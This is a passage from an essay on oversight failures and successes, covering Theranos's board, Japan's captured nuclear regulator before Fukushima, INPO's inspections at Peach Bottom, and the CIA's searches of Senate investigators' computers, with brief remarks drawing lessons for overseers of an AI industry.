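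Elizabeth Holmes would have 99% of the votes if she held half of the shares, and a majority even if she held only 1%. The SEC described her voting control as almost complete.

MedCity News' *Did Elizabeth Holmes take away too much power from Theranos shareholders?* quotes Charles Elson, a governance scholar at the University of Delaware, who said that if the directors wanted to fire such a chief executive, she could replace them first. The company replied that Holmes had already owned a controlling stake and that a majority of independent shareholders had approved the new shares. If so, Holmes already had control, and the change let her keep it even if she sold most of the company.

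Votes may not have been the only obstacle. In *Bad Blood* (2018), his book about Theranos, Carreyrou reports that the directors decided to replace Holmes in 2008, after two senior employees warned them that the company's revenue forecasts were unrealistic. The chairman was Donald Lucas, a venture capitalist who had helped take the software company Oracle public, according to an extract published by KQED. When the directors called Holmes in to tell her, she admitted mistakes, promised to change and, over about two hours, talked them out of it. She later dismissed both employees.

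Carreyrou's account rests on interviews, so it is less certain than the trial testimony, and it is unclear whether Holmes already controlled the vote in 2008. But if Carreyrou is right, the directors backed down after she apologized, and she didn't need to use any votes. The only replacement they had ready was one of the directors, and they had no findings of their own against which to judge her promises.

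By late 2013 the directors could not have removed Holmes against her will, but they still had some leverage. Theranos was down to about $15 million in cash and needed new investors. If the former secretaries of state and the general had refused to approve a sale of shares until an outsider tested the machine, Holmes could have replaced them, but she would have had to explain their removal to prospective investors. They could also have resigned together publicly, or written to CMS as a junior laboratory worker eventually did.

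The SEC made Holmes give up her voting control in March 2018 as part of the settlement, according to its *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018). Theranos dissolved later that year.

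## Nuclear plants in Japan and Pennsylvania: a captured regulator and inspectors who were heeded

Japan's nuclear inspectors, like those who examined Theranos's laboratory, had state authority. In July 2000 an insider told their agency that the country's largest power company had falsified safety records, and the agency asked the company to investigate. Years later the agency's successor let the company postpone earthquake checks at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down after a tsunami in March 2011.

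At Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, control-room operators slept on duty in the 1980s. The federal regulator shut the plant in March 1987. Inspectors employed by the nuclear industry itself then told the owner's board that the company's senior executives were responsible, and its president and chief executive both left in 1988.

### A regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power

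Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up its own inquiry into the accident, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC). Its ten members could request documents and ask the Diet to use its investigative powers. They spent about 900 hours questioning more than 1,000 people and reported in July 2012. According to Kurokawa and Ninomiya (2018), in *Examining Regulatory Capture*, the Diet had never commissioned an independent inquiry like it before. Kiyoshi Kurokawa chaired the commission, so he is defending his own findings.

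NAIIC counted 146,520 residents who had to leave their homes under government orders. Sixty patients from hospitals and nursing homes died that March from complications of the evacuation.

The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), answered to the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). NISA was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote the safety guidelines. It started inside a government agency founded to help the nuclear industry grow. In 2007, after an earthquake caused a fire and a radiation leak at another TEPCO plant, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advised Japan to make its regulator clearly independent. It gave the same advice after Fukushima, as The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) reports.

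Japanese ministries move their officials from post to post, so someone who enforced safety rules at NISA could expect to work later for superiors who wanted more reactors. Some senior officials also retired into the industry, a practice called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators* describes this movement between government and the companies. Toru Ishida, for example, stepped down as head of the ministry's energy agency in 2010 and became an adviser to TEPCO in January 2011.

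The rules were weaker as a result. NISA let the power companies decide for themselves whether to prepare for severe accidents, including those caused by natural disasters. It had no legal power to make old plants meet new standards, known as back-fitting. TEPCO feared new requirements would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits, so it lobbied against them through the industry's federation.

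In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its guide to earthquake safety, and NISA told operators to check their plants against it. The interim reports TEPCO sent in 2009 showed that four Fukushima Daiichi reactors had very limited earthquake protection. TEPCO then decided internally to postpone its final report from June 2009 to January 2016. Kurokawa and Ninomiya write that NISA knew reinforcement was needed and tacitly accepted the delay. TEPCO had not reinforced reactors 1 to 3 when the earthquake came.

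NAIIC called this relationship regulatory capture, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. Weak law explains part of it, since NISA could not enforce a back-fitting rule that did not exist. The Nuclear Safety Commission's conduct is harder to explain by weak law, because the commission controlled its own guidelines. In 2006 it began revising its advice on disaster preparation to match new international standards. The commission worried that residents who had often heard that nuclear power was safe would ask why they needed more protection, and that their doubts would strengthen opposition to a plan to burn plutonium fuel. It did not substantially adopt the standards, and the revision was still unfinished in March 2011.

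The accident also revealed how little the regulators knew without TEPCO. Senior people from NISA and the commission went to advise Prime Minister Naoto Kan at his office but could not adequately answer his group's questions. TEPCO had a video link between its head office and the plant, and the government had a separate one between its own offices, but nobody connected the two. Kan's staff eventually bypassed the regulators and dealt with TEPCO directly, which NAIIC thought added to the confusion. The earthquake had damaged communications, so even a well-informed regulator would have struggled, but one with engineers who knew the reactors could at least have explained what the few available readings meant.

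### The inspection records of 2002

The insider was Kei Sugaoka, an inspector who had worked on TEPCO's reactors for General Electric (GE). On 3 July 2000, he sent a letter giving his real name and address to the energy agency then in charge of nuclear safety. He reported that TEPCO had falsified records of cracks in reactor parts at Fukushima Daiichi. According to CNIC's *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups*, a newsletter article from a Japanese anti-nuclear group, TEPCO had also had an inspection video edited to hide repairs.

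The agency told TEPCO the next day to check for irregular reports. TEPCO replied within hours that it could not confirm any. Government inspectors visited the plant in September and found nothing, and in December the agency told TEPCO to check again. At some point it also gave TEPCO the informant's name, although government policy was to conceal it. The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002) adds that the government had been claiming to put his protection first.

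NISA took over the case when it was created in January 2001. According to some sources in Modern Power Systems' *GE's involvement*, it couldn't confirm the first allegations because TEPCO had repaired the equipment and destroyed the inspection records. NISA kept in touch with Sugaoka, who gave it a second lead, but it still relied on TEPCO to gather evidence against itself. TEPCO's chronology records a meeting at which NISA suggested that the company ask GE for information. GE answered that the man in charge of the work no longer worked there.

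NISA's officials later said they had needed time to protect the whistleblower, which is hard to accept because the agency had passed on his name. They also said they had not known whether they had the right to investigate. That may well be true, since many of the false records came from inspections that TEPCO carried out voluntarily, but it would mean that NISA had not settled the question in two years.

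On 29 August 2002 NISA announced that TEPCO had falsified inspection reports and hidden this for years, and TEPCO admitted it the same evening. NS Energy reports that there were 29 suspect records from eight reactors at three plants. The following Monday TEPCO said that its chairman, Hiroshi Araki, its president, Nobuya Minami, and a vice president would resign. The Japan Times' *Tepco chairman, president announce resignations over nuclear coverups* (2002) names two advisers who were also leaving, Gaishi Hiraiwa and Sho Nasu. By spring 2003 TEPCO had also had to stop all 17 of its reactors for checks.

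Araki and Minami soon returned as advisers to the company, according to a press article reprinted in Subrealism's *Culture of Complicity* (2011). Other executives lost their positions and later found jobs at firms that did business with TEPCO.

The new leaders did not promptly uncover all of the falsification either. In January 2007 TEPCO admitted that it had falsified technical data nearly 200 times between 1977 and 2002 to pass compulsory government inspections, as Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants* reports. It had looked for these cases because the ministry asked it to. Replacing TEPCO's top executives in 2002 had punished a cover-up but had not given the regulator, NISA, its own copy of the records, so NISA still relied mainly on TEPCO to find out what the company had done.

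### A tsunami estimate that reached NISA four days early

In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that an earthquake off Fukushima like one that had struck further north in 1896 would produce waves of 8.4 to 15.7 metres at the company's two plants there. Fukushima Daiichi was prepared for waves of 5.7 metres, according to Japan Press Weekly (2011).

TEPCO asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question in October 2008. Ichiro Takekuro, an executive vice president, later received the results, and in December engineers ran a second calculation with a different method. *TEPCO knew of tsunami danger in 2008* (2011) reports that the company gave both sets of results to NISA on 7 March 2011. On 11 March, waves about 14 metres high hit the plant and knocked out the power needed to cool the reactors.

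TEPCO said in its defence that the calculation had been a voluntary trial. A spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International (*TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*) that it assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models", meaning nobody had good evidence that such an earthquake could occur off Fukushima. This is a fair point about the science. A company cannot build a sea wall for every result a model produces, and TEPCO did ask outside engineers for advice.

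It is a much weaker reason for not telling the regulator. Yoshinori Moriyama of NISA said after the accident that government panels should have reviewed even tentative results and that TEPCO should have reported them earlier. But his agency was in a poor position to complain, because it had let TEPCO postpone the final earthquake report by more than six years, and that report would probably have had to deal with tsunamis. NISA had also known for years that a large wave might flood vital equipment. So although information asymmetry explains why NISA did not have the 15.7-metre figure, it does not explain why the agency had stopped pressing for answers.

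Nobody treated the matter as urgent, even at the meeting on 7 March. TEPCO said it would review tsunami preparations at its plants by mid-April, according to an Associated Press report in The Hindu.

Four days before that meeting, TEPCO and two other power companies had asked the staff of a government earthquake panel to change a draft report. The draft suggested that a huge tsunami like one in 869 could strike the same coast again, and the panel softened the wording, as The Japan Times' *Tsunami alert softened days before 3/11* (2012) reports. One of the companies was Japan Atomic Power, which was smaller than TEPCO. Despite the same scientific doubts, it had responded to earlier warnings by building protective walls at its Tokai plant, further down the coast, and the plant escaped a severe accident.

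### The 2012 reform and its no-return rule

The Diet passed a law in June 2012 that abolished NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry, replaced them that September. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners for fixed terms with the Diet's consent. New safety requirements took effect in July 2013, and operators now have to bring old plants up to current standards.

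The law also has a "no-return rule", which bars officials who join the authority's staff from transferring back to the parts of government that promote nuclear power. The rule is meant to keep them from treating a safety post as a brief stop in a career that somebody else controls. The law allowed exceptions in unavoidable cases for the first five years, and it does not forbid a return to a ministry's other work. The authority also needed experienced staff when it opened, and most of them came from NISA.

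Kurokawa and Ninomiya judged the reforms "cosmetic" in 2018 and said that the Diet had done little to monitor the new regulator. Their criticism had some outside support, since an IAEA team had found in January 2016 that the inspection rules were too rigid for inspectors to react quickly to a problem. The team's leader, Philippe Jamet, said inspectors should be able to go where they wanted at any time. Japan then changed the law, and an inspection system with freer access began in 2020.

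Events since then make "cosmetic" look too harsh. Japan Atomic Power could not rule out an active fault beneath its Tsuruga 2 reactor, so in November 2024 the authority refused to let the reactor restart. This was the first such refusal under the new standards, and NISA would probably not have made it.

The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022), which examined the position ten years after the disaster, makes a different criticism. It calls Japanese regulation "homework style" because, although the requirements may be the strictest in the world, operators aim to meet them and then believe they have achieved safety. A company that has met the requirements has no reason to look for a hazard the rules don't mention, such as the tsunami estimated in 2008.

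### What the revolving door does

The no-return rule targets one kind of revolving door, the movement of people between an overseer and the organisations it oversees. The usual worry is that officials who hope for a job in the industry will go easy on it. But they might instead be tough to show their skill, since a company may want to hire the person who gave it the most trouble.

Studies of other regulators support both ideas. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who had brought civil cases over misleading accounts. They measured toughness by the share of investors' losses that a case recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the lawyers named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later moved to private law firms had generally been tougher, although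 those based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators through their published CVs in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. If banks had been rewarding leniency with jobs, more should have left when enforcement was slack. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi prefer the explanation that knowledge of the rules is worth more when regulators are enforcing them. But officials could then profit from rules that only they understand.

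Patent examiners fit the usual worry about revolving doors better. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that these patents tended to be lower in quality.

One difference may be who can see the official's work. A lawyer wins a difficult case in open court, where dozens of firms that might hire her can watch, while few people outside the applicant's company will ever study an examiner's decision. Japan's nuclear regulators were more like the examiner. A retiring official who knew reactors had only about ten power companies to choose from, and these lobbied together, so a reputation for toughness with one would have reached the others. The owners of any very scarce technology are also likely to be few, so the evidence on SEC lawyers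 is less reassuring for a custodian's regulator than it looks.

But a complete ban on moves between the industry and its regulator would deprive the regulator of people it needs. NISA was weak partly because its staff knew too little about reactors, and most people who do understand them have worked for the companies that run them. The American industry's own inspectorate was an extreme case, since it borrowed inspectors from the companies it inspected.

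### Asleep at the controls

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, another Pennsylvania plant, in March 1979. They did so on the recommendation of a panel set up by President Jimmy Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO is a private body with no power to impose fines or close plants. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, watch operators at work, inspect the equipment and grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

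Philadelphia Electric Company ran Peach Bottom and co-owned it with several other utilities. The fullest record of what INPO found there is a letter dated 11 January 1988 from INPO's president, Zack Pate, to a committee of the company's directors. Austin (1988), then the company's president, forwarded the letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

INPO's inspectors saw clear signs of decline at Peach Bottom in December 1984. They told the chief executive, James Everett, and the chief operating officer, John Austin, that plant managers were reluctant to enforce high standards because they thought headquarters might overrule them. The inspectors returned a year later, ahead of schedule, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to Everett that standards there were "unacceptably low", and wrote again when the executives became defensive. In April 1986 he met both men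 privately about an error with the reactor's control rods.

The NRC was giving the company similar warnings. In June 1986 it fined Philadelphia Electric $200,000 for repeated operator mistakes, according to an NRC document, and a senior official wrote to Everett. The head of the commission met him privately that November. In the same month, INPO raised its grade from 5 to 4 because some things had improved.

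In late 1986 the company hired six GE engineers to sit with the operators on each shift and make them more professional. The operators resented them and once kept an engineer out of the area around the controls. The engineers saw people asleep at work and told the company's managers. When nothing changed, they told the NRC.

GE's people exposed the problems at both Fukushima and Peach Bottom. Japan's agency asked TEPCO to check the allegation, while the NRC began its own investigation. The first stage confirmed the information, Stello (1988) told the commissioners in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both Peach Bottom reactors to shut down. It no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely, and it blamed corporate management as well as the operators, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation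 Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988).

In interviews, the company's own investigators later heard allegations against nearly every operator. Some had played video games in the control room or fought with rubber bands and balls of paper. One witness described a time when everybody in the room was asleep.

### Taking the criticism to the board

Pate's letter lists warnings to Everett and Austin from January 1985 onwards, but no briefing for the directors until 28 August 1987, nearly five months after the shutdown. By then the board had formed a special committee on nuclear oversight, which invited Pate to come. He told the committee that the company's approach to running nuclear plants "has not changed, and is unlikely to change noticeably in the foreseeable future". He said the recovery plan had useful steps and might even persuade the NRC, but the improvements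 would not last.

The executives instead blamed the operators and argued that Limerick, the company's newer plant, was doing well. Two weeks after the briefing, Austin told Pate that an outside consultant had studied the matter in depth and found that the trouble was confined to Peach Bottom. The next day the consulting firm's president told Pate the opposite, and said he had made this clear to the executives weeks before. Pate was careful not to accuse either man of dishonesty. Directors who heard only from management would have believed that an independent expert had cleared management.

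On 14 September the company still publicly told the NRC's commissioners that the problems were mainly at the plant. Lando Zech, the NRC's chairman, gave its executives what a spokesman called the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard from Zech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). Austin later reported that the reaction was about what they had expected.

INPO inspected again that month and put Peach Bottom back in the lowest category. In October, when its team presented its findings on headquarters, Everett asked in effect why they were telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised. In December INPO asked to see the company's interviews about sleeping on shift. The company refused at first, then let one INPO manager read them at its offices. He found about seven inches of paper and no written analysis.

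Three members of the directors' committee travelled to Atlanta on 16 December to hear Pate's case, and the long letter followed in January. Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but he held headquarters responsible. The plant manager and many operators had lost their jobs, but nobody at headquarters seemed to have. Pate wrote that the operators would conclude that the company had made them scapegoats.

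He also made the letter hard to suppress by supplying a copy for each director and asking Everett to pass it to the plant's co-owners, the NRC and the company's nuclear insurer. The insurer already required INPO's reports on the company's reactors as a condition of cover.

Austin sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January with a note that it raised no new substantive issues. He accepted full responsibility on behalf of senior management and listed the changes so far, including 29 people hired from outside. He resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), an anti-nuclear group. Everett was still chairman and chief executive on 12 February, when Philadelphia Electric Company issued part of its *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988) with a statement under his name. He left later that year, and Joseph Paquette succeeded him. The NRC allowed the plant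 to restart in 1989.

INPO's letter probably mattered a good deal, but the directors also had reason to act because two reactors were earning nothing and the regulator had just publicly rejected the executives' explanation. If the plant had been running in January 1988, the board might not have acted on the letter.

### Peers, directors and a regulator

Kurokawa and Ninomiya blame much of the Japanese failure on national habits, including a reluctance to dissent. GEPR (2012) objects that capture is an idea from economics and is clearly not "made in Japan". INPO's findings at Peach Bottom support the objection. Managers there would not confront their staff and used long-standing practice as an excuse for changing nothing. Philadelphia Electric had much the same bad habits as TEPCO, but its overseers were able to overcome them.

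INPO's inspectors had run reactors themselves, and they went to see the plant. An experienced operator notices within a few days the slack discipline that a list of rules can miss. The inspectors also gave the board evidence it could use without any expertise of its own. The special committee did not need to understand control rods to see that four years of inspections had found the same faults. The NRC could keep the reactors shut until it was satisfied, whatever the company or INPO thought.

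*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the sociologist Joseph Rees's study of INPO, explains why utilities criticised one another so frankly. After Three Mile Island, every utility with a reactor knew that an accident at another company's plant could turn the public and the regulators against its own. The utilities also shared insurance. INPO's most effective tool was embarrassment, since it revealed plants' grades to the assembled chief executives at a private yearly meeting. Utilities mostly served separate areas and did not compete for customers, so they had little to gain from a neighbour's failure. Rivals in a competitive industry such as AI may feel less solidarity. Rees also thought that INPO's ability to persuade utilities depended on the NRC's backing.

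The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reached a similar view on how to make oil drilling safer. It heard evidence from Pate in August 2010, and in its 2011 report it considered whether the oil industry could build something like INPO, which by then inspected 66 nuclear sites every two years. The commission wanted self-policing as "an important supplement to government oversight", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, and it also proposed strengthening the government regulator.

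INPO's own record at Peach Bottom explains that caution. Its inspectors raised the plant's grade in November 1986, within months of operators falling asleep at the controls. Operators know when a visiting team is in the room, so it took engineers who were there on every shift to see what happened the rest of the time.

In his letter, Pate complained that the company was adding too many monitors outside the normal chain of command, and he thought the GE engineers had probably made the operators behave worse. He may have been right that a manager takes less responsibility when half a dozen committees are checking his work. Still, without the engineers the NRC would have learned of the sleeping later, or not at all. Pate's objection is better taken as advice to have a few monitors who report directly to somebody who will act.

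INPO also depends on the companies it inspects, which are its members and fund it. Philadelphia Electric could legally refuse to give it documents. Utilities accept INPO's frankness largely because it keeps its reports confidential. This confidentiality may lead managers to admit more, but it also prevents residents near a badly run plant from learning its grade. Pate marked even his letter to the board "private and confidential", and it might have stayed private if he had not asked for the NRC to see it.

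The secrecy extended to the directors for too long. INPO sent its worst findings to Everett, who also chaired the board, so the only director sure to receive them was the man INPO was criticising. If Pate had sent every director his January 1986 letter, they would have had nearly fifteen months to act before the regulator did.

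## The US Senate and the CIA: oversight on the agency's own computers

When the nuclear industry's inspectors asked Philadelphia Electric for its interviews about sleeping operators, the company let one man read them at its offices. The US Senate accepted a similar but much larger arrangement in 2009. Its investigators spent years reading secret records of how the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. They worked in a building the CIA leased, on computers it owned and ran.

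The investigators were on the staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the CIA. The committee finished its study and published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014. By then, CIA employees had removed documents from the investigators' reach, searched their side of the network and read some of their emails. The agency had also reported the investigators to the Justice Department for a possible crime.

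The committee's chairman, the California Democrat Dianne Feinstein, gave her account in *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report* (2014), a speech to the Senate on 11 March. The CIA's inspector general, an internal watchdog whom the president appoints, criticised five agency employees in *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014). A panel set up by the CIA's director then rejected most of that criticism in its *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014). The three accounts agree on most of the events but not on who was at fault.

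### An agreement nobody signed

The CIA began the programme in 2002 and at first briefed only the committee's chairman and vice chairman. The other members heard about it in September 2006, hours before President George W. Bush made it public. In December 2007 *The New York Times* revealed that the agency had destroyed videotapes of early interrogations. Michael Hayden, then the director, assured the committee that written cables described the sessions just as well, and let two staff members read thousands of them. They found that the CIA had treated prisoners far more harshly than it had told the committee. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full investigation.

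Feinstein wanted the CIA to send the records to the committee's own offices, as it had in earlier investigations. Leon Panetta, the new CIA director, proposed a reading facility in northern Virginia instead. According to the accountability board, the committee had threatened a subpoena for unredacted records, including real names and the locations of secret prisons. The CIA agreed to show them, provided that committee staff read them on its premises. It was a reasonable bargain for the committee, which avoided a court fight and saw far more than Theranos's directors or Japan's nuclear regulators did.

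In a June 2009 letter, the committee asked for a separate computer system with a drive that only its members and staff could open. CIA technicians would be allowed to maintain the system but not to copy or share what they saw there. Panetta replied that other CIA staff would need access too, for example to load documents. Nobody signed a final agreement, and the two sides never settled what would happen if one of them suspected a security breach.

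Outside contractors read every page several times before the investigators saw it, to remove irrelevant material and anything the president might claim as privileged. Feinstein put the total at 6.2 million pages. The pages arrived without an index, so the investigators asked for a search tool, and the CIA installed one made by Google. The investigators also printed important documents or copied them to their own drive.

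The CIA never built the separate system. It kept everyone's documents in a common database, where permissions determined who could open each document, and its technicians could see the whole network. Monitoring software recorded nearly everything users did. Each time the investigators logged in, they had to accept a warning that the agency might monitor them and that they had "no expectation of privacy". The CIA could therefore find out which of its documents the investigators had read.

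### Missing documents and an internal review

In May 2010 the investigators noticed that some documents had disappeared. CIA employees at the site first denied removing anything, then blamed computer contractors, and then said the White House had ordered the removal. The White House denied giving the order. Feinstein eventually learned that the CIA had withdrawn about 870 documents or pages in February and another 50 in May.

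The accountability board gives a less sinister explanation for the removal of 926 documents, which are probably the same ones. It says somebody had mixed them in with the committee's files before the CIA checked them for privilege. The White House then reviewed them, and the agency returned most but kept those it considered privileged. The CIA apologised to the committee. Feinstein says the White House and the agency also promised not to enter the committee's part of the network again without permission, but the board mentions only a promise not to remove documents without notice.

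Even if the first removal was an honest mistake, the staff could detect it only because they remembered what they had read. The collection ran to millions of pages and had no index, so they would probably not have noticed the removal of a document they had not yet opened.

That same year the staff found drafts of the Panetta review. Panetta had asked CIA employees to summarise the records they were giving the committee, and Feinstein said these summaries acknowledged serious wrongdoing by the agency. Most of them later disappeared from the network too, but the staff had kept copies.

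It is still unclear how the committee got the drafts. Feinstein said the staff had found them with the CIA's search tool and did not know whether the agency had provided them on purpose, by accident or through a whistleblower. The accountability board reports that a flaw in the tool, which the CIA did not fix until April 2013, let committee staff reach protected files. The agency's security analysts concluded that someone had gone straight to the folder and copied the drafts, but they couldn't explain how that person knew where to look. An investigator acting in good faith could have followed a faulty search result there. Some drafts were marked as privileged, but according to Feinstein so were some of the thousands of other internal documents the CIA had given the committee.

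The committee approved its study in December 2012. According to Feinstein, the CIA's formal reply in June 2013 disputed points that the agency's own internal review had accepted. Committee staff then carried a printed part of that review to a safe in the Senate. Under the 2009 letters, CIA reviewers were supposed to check documents before they left the building. The staff broke this agreement by skipping the check and blacking out the sensitive names themselves. But the CIA had already destroyed tapes and withdrawn documents, and it couldn't delete a printout in the Senate's safe.

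### The searches of January 2014

Late in 2013 Feinstein asked the CIA for the complete review. The agency refused in January, arguing that the documents were confidential internal deliberations. Its lawyers suspected that the committee already had them, because a draft of the committee's study contained wording similar to the review's and one investigator had mentioned having "seen the real response".

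John Brennan, the director since 2013, explained the search that followed in a letter to Feinstein, which he later sent to his staff with CIA's *Message from the Director* (2014). He wrote that the agency had no record of giving the committee these documents, so if the investigators had them, the network, which held highly classified information, might have a security flaw. His concern was legitimate because the records included the real names of agents and the CIA was legally responsible for protecting them. But Feinstein complained that nobody had asked her staff whether they had the review or where they had found it.

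On 9 and 10 January, CIA technicians searched the network for the files by name and found them on the committee's Democratic staff's drives. According to PBS, officials on both sides said the agency had created a fake Senate account to see which documents the investigators could open. An agency lawyer told the accountability board that this was a test of whether the search tool still had its old flaw.

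The lawyers next asked the team that monitors the CIA's networks whether anyone had opened or printed the files. One lawyer told the team in writing to look only at the disputed documents and to avoid a "fishing expedition". The inspector general found no evidence that Brennan had ordered this second search or knew about it when it started. But the lawyer who requested it told the board that Brennan had asked for the information three times in four days. The board concluded that the two had misunderstood each other, because Brennan did not realise what kind of search his questions would require.

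On 14 January Brennan ordered a halt. He told Feinstein about the search the next day and proposed a joint investigation, which she declined. The CIA's Office of Security went ahead anyway, searching all the Democratic staff's emails on the network for keywords and reading some of them. The board counted five emails in the office's report, none of them substantive.

The accounts differ on why the office carried on. The inspector general's public *Summary of Report* (2014) describes the office as unaware of Brennan's order. According to his longer classified report, the office asked for permission to continue alone but did not wait for an answer. The accountability board accepted a third account, that a security official thought the order applied only to the joint investigation.

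On 7 February the CIA's acting general counsel reported the Senate investigators to the Justice Department for possible unauthorised access to agency files. He had been the chief lawyer of the unit that ran the interrogation programme, and Feinstein said the study mentioned him by name more than 1,600 times. She called his report a potential attempt to intimidate her staff. The inspector general found that the lawyer had based his report on inaccurate information he had been given. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side.

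### Denial, apology and no discipline

Brennan was speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, on the day of Feinstein's speech. Asked whether the CIA had hacked into Senate computers, he replied that "nothing could be further from the truth", according to the transcript in the Council's *CIA Director Brennan Denies Hacking Allegations*. He may have been right in a narrow sense, because the technicians had used their normal powers on the CIA's own network. He had also admitted to a search in his January letter. But few people who heard his answer would have guessed that his agency had looked through the committee's drives and read its emails.

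The inspector general sent Brennan his findings on 18 July. Two lawyers and three technicians had improperly entered the committee's drives or caused others to do so, and the technicians had not been candid when his office first interviewed them. Brennan then apologised to Feinstein and the committee's senior Republican, Saxby Chambliss, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA apologizes, admits it improperly searched Senate computers* (2014). VICE News' *The Google Search That Made the CIA Spy on the US Senate* reports that he had also drafted a written apology but did not sign or send it. The letter he sent four days later contained no apology and promised an accountability board.

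Brennan chose Evan Bayh, a former Democratic senator who had served on the intelligence committee, to lead the board. The other members were Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel, and three senior CIA officers, according to CIA (2015). The board unanimously recommended no discipline for any of the five employees.

Their main reason was the lack of an agreement. The inspector general thought the 2009 letters had created a "common understanding" that allowed only technicians into the committee's drives. The board replied that the letters did not cover a suspected security breach, and that CIA staff had often searched the committee's side for agency documents, sometimes at the investigators' request. The lawyers had also told their colleagues to stay away from the committee's own work. The board called the reading of emails inappropriate but a mistake, and none of the five had ordered it.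 The inspector general had kept no transcript of the technicians' interviews, so the board couldn't tell whether the technicians had dodged a question.

The board makes a good case for the technicians, who were following instructions from lawyers, but its defence of the search itself is weaker. An investigator who asks for help finding a document has not consented to the agency looking for evidence against her. The CIA was also partly to blame for the missing agreement, because it ran the network and had already fallen out with the committee over access in 2010.

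Just Security notes that the agency's leadership had picked the board, and argues that CIA managers repeatedly use such panels to override the inspector general. The board had to consider what Brennan himself had asked for, although he had appointed its members and would receive its recommendations. It had no authority to examine the investigators' conduct, so nobody gave a full independent account of both sides.

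### What the committee achieved

The full study runs to about 6,700 pages and is still classified. The committee voted in April 2014 to send its summary and findings to President Barack Obama for declassification, and published them on 9 December, according to Document Afterlives. In the summary, the committee counted at least 119 prisoners and concluded that at least 26 of them did not meet the legal standard for detention. It also found that the CIA had misled the White House, Congress and the Justice Department about how well the harsh methods worked.

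The CIA accepted some of these findings and disputed others. Republican members had withdrawn from the investigation, and six of them published their own views. The study is still a remarkable record for an oversight body that worked on the computers of the agency it was investigating. The investigators could support their conclusions with CIA cables and emails, so the agency had to argue about what the documents meant.

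The study also influenced the law. Obama had banned the harsh methods by executive order in 2009, but a later president could have cancelled it. In 2015 Congress passed an amendment from Feinstein and John McCain, a Republican senator who had survived torture as a prisoner of war. It limits interrogations by any US agency to the methods in the Army's field manual. The Senate approved it 78 to 21, with many Republicans in favour.

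But the committee could not make Brennan answer the 12 written questions Feinstein sent him about the search, at least not before her speech. It had no power to discipline CIA employees or dismiss Brennan. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Brennan said of the president, "He is the one who can ask me to stay or to go." BuzzFeed News' *I Have "Full Confidence" In CIA Director, Obama Says* reports that the day after the inspector general's findings became public, Obama said some CIA staff had shown "very poor judgment" but that he had full confidence in Brennan. Brennan stayed until Obama left office in January 2017.

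### Who can dismiss the overseer

Brennan couldn't dismiss the people who investigated him either. The committee's staff worked for the Senate. Under federal law, only the president can remove the CIA's inspector general, and he must give the congressional intelligence committees his reasons. This protection probably made it easier for the inspector general, David Buckley, to contradict the director. Buckley announced his resignation in January 2015, days before the CIA released the accountability board's report, according to The Washington Times (2015).

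An overseer whom only the president can remove is still vulnerable if the president wants less oversight. On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Donald Trump dismissed about 17 federal inspectors general. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them because he could have given notice and dismissed them again after 30 days.

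Her reasoning shows how little the law protects inspectors general. A president needs no particular grounds to remove one and only has to send Congress a written explanation and wait a month. Congress can use that month to object or to ask what the inspector was investigating, but it can keep him in office only by passing a new law or persuading the president to change his mind.

Within days Trump also removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The five-seat board reviews whether counterterrorism programmes respect Americans' rights, and it can read classified records. One Republican remained, so the board no longer had the three members it needs for a quorum. Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The law gives members six-year terms but doesn't say whether the president may dismiss them early. Judge Reggie Walton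 decided in May 2025 that a body created to give independent advice must have some protection from dismissal, and ordered the government to let the two men return. An appeals court suspended his order that summer.

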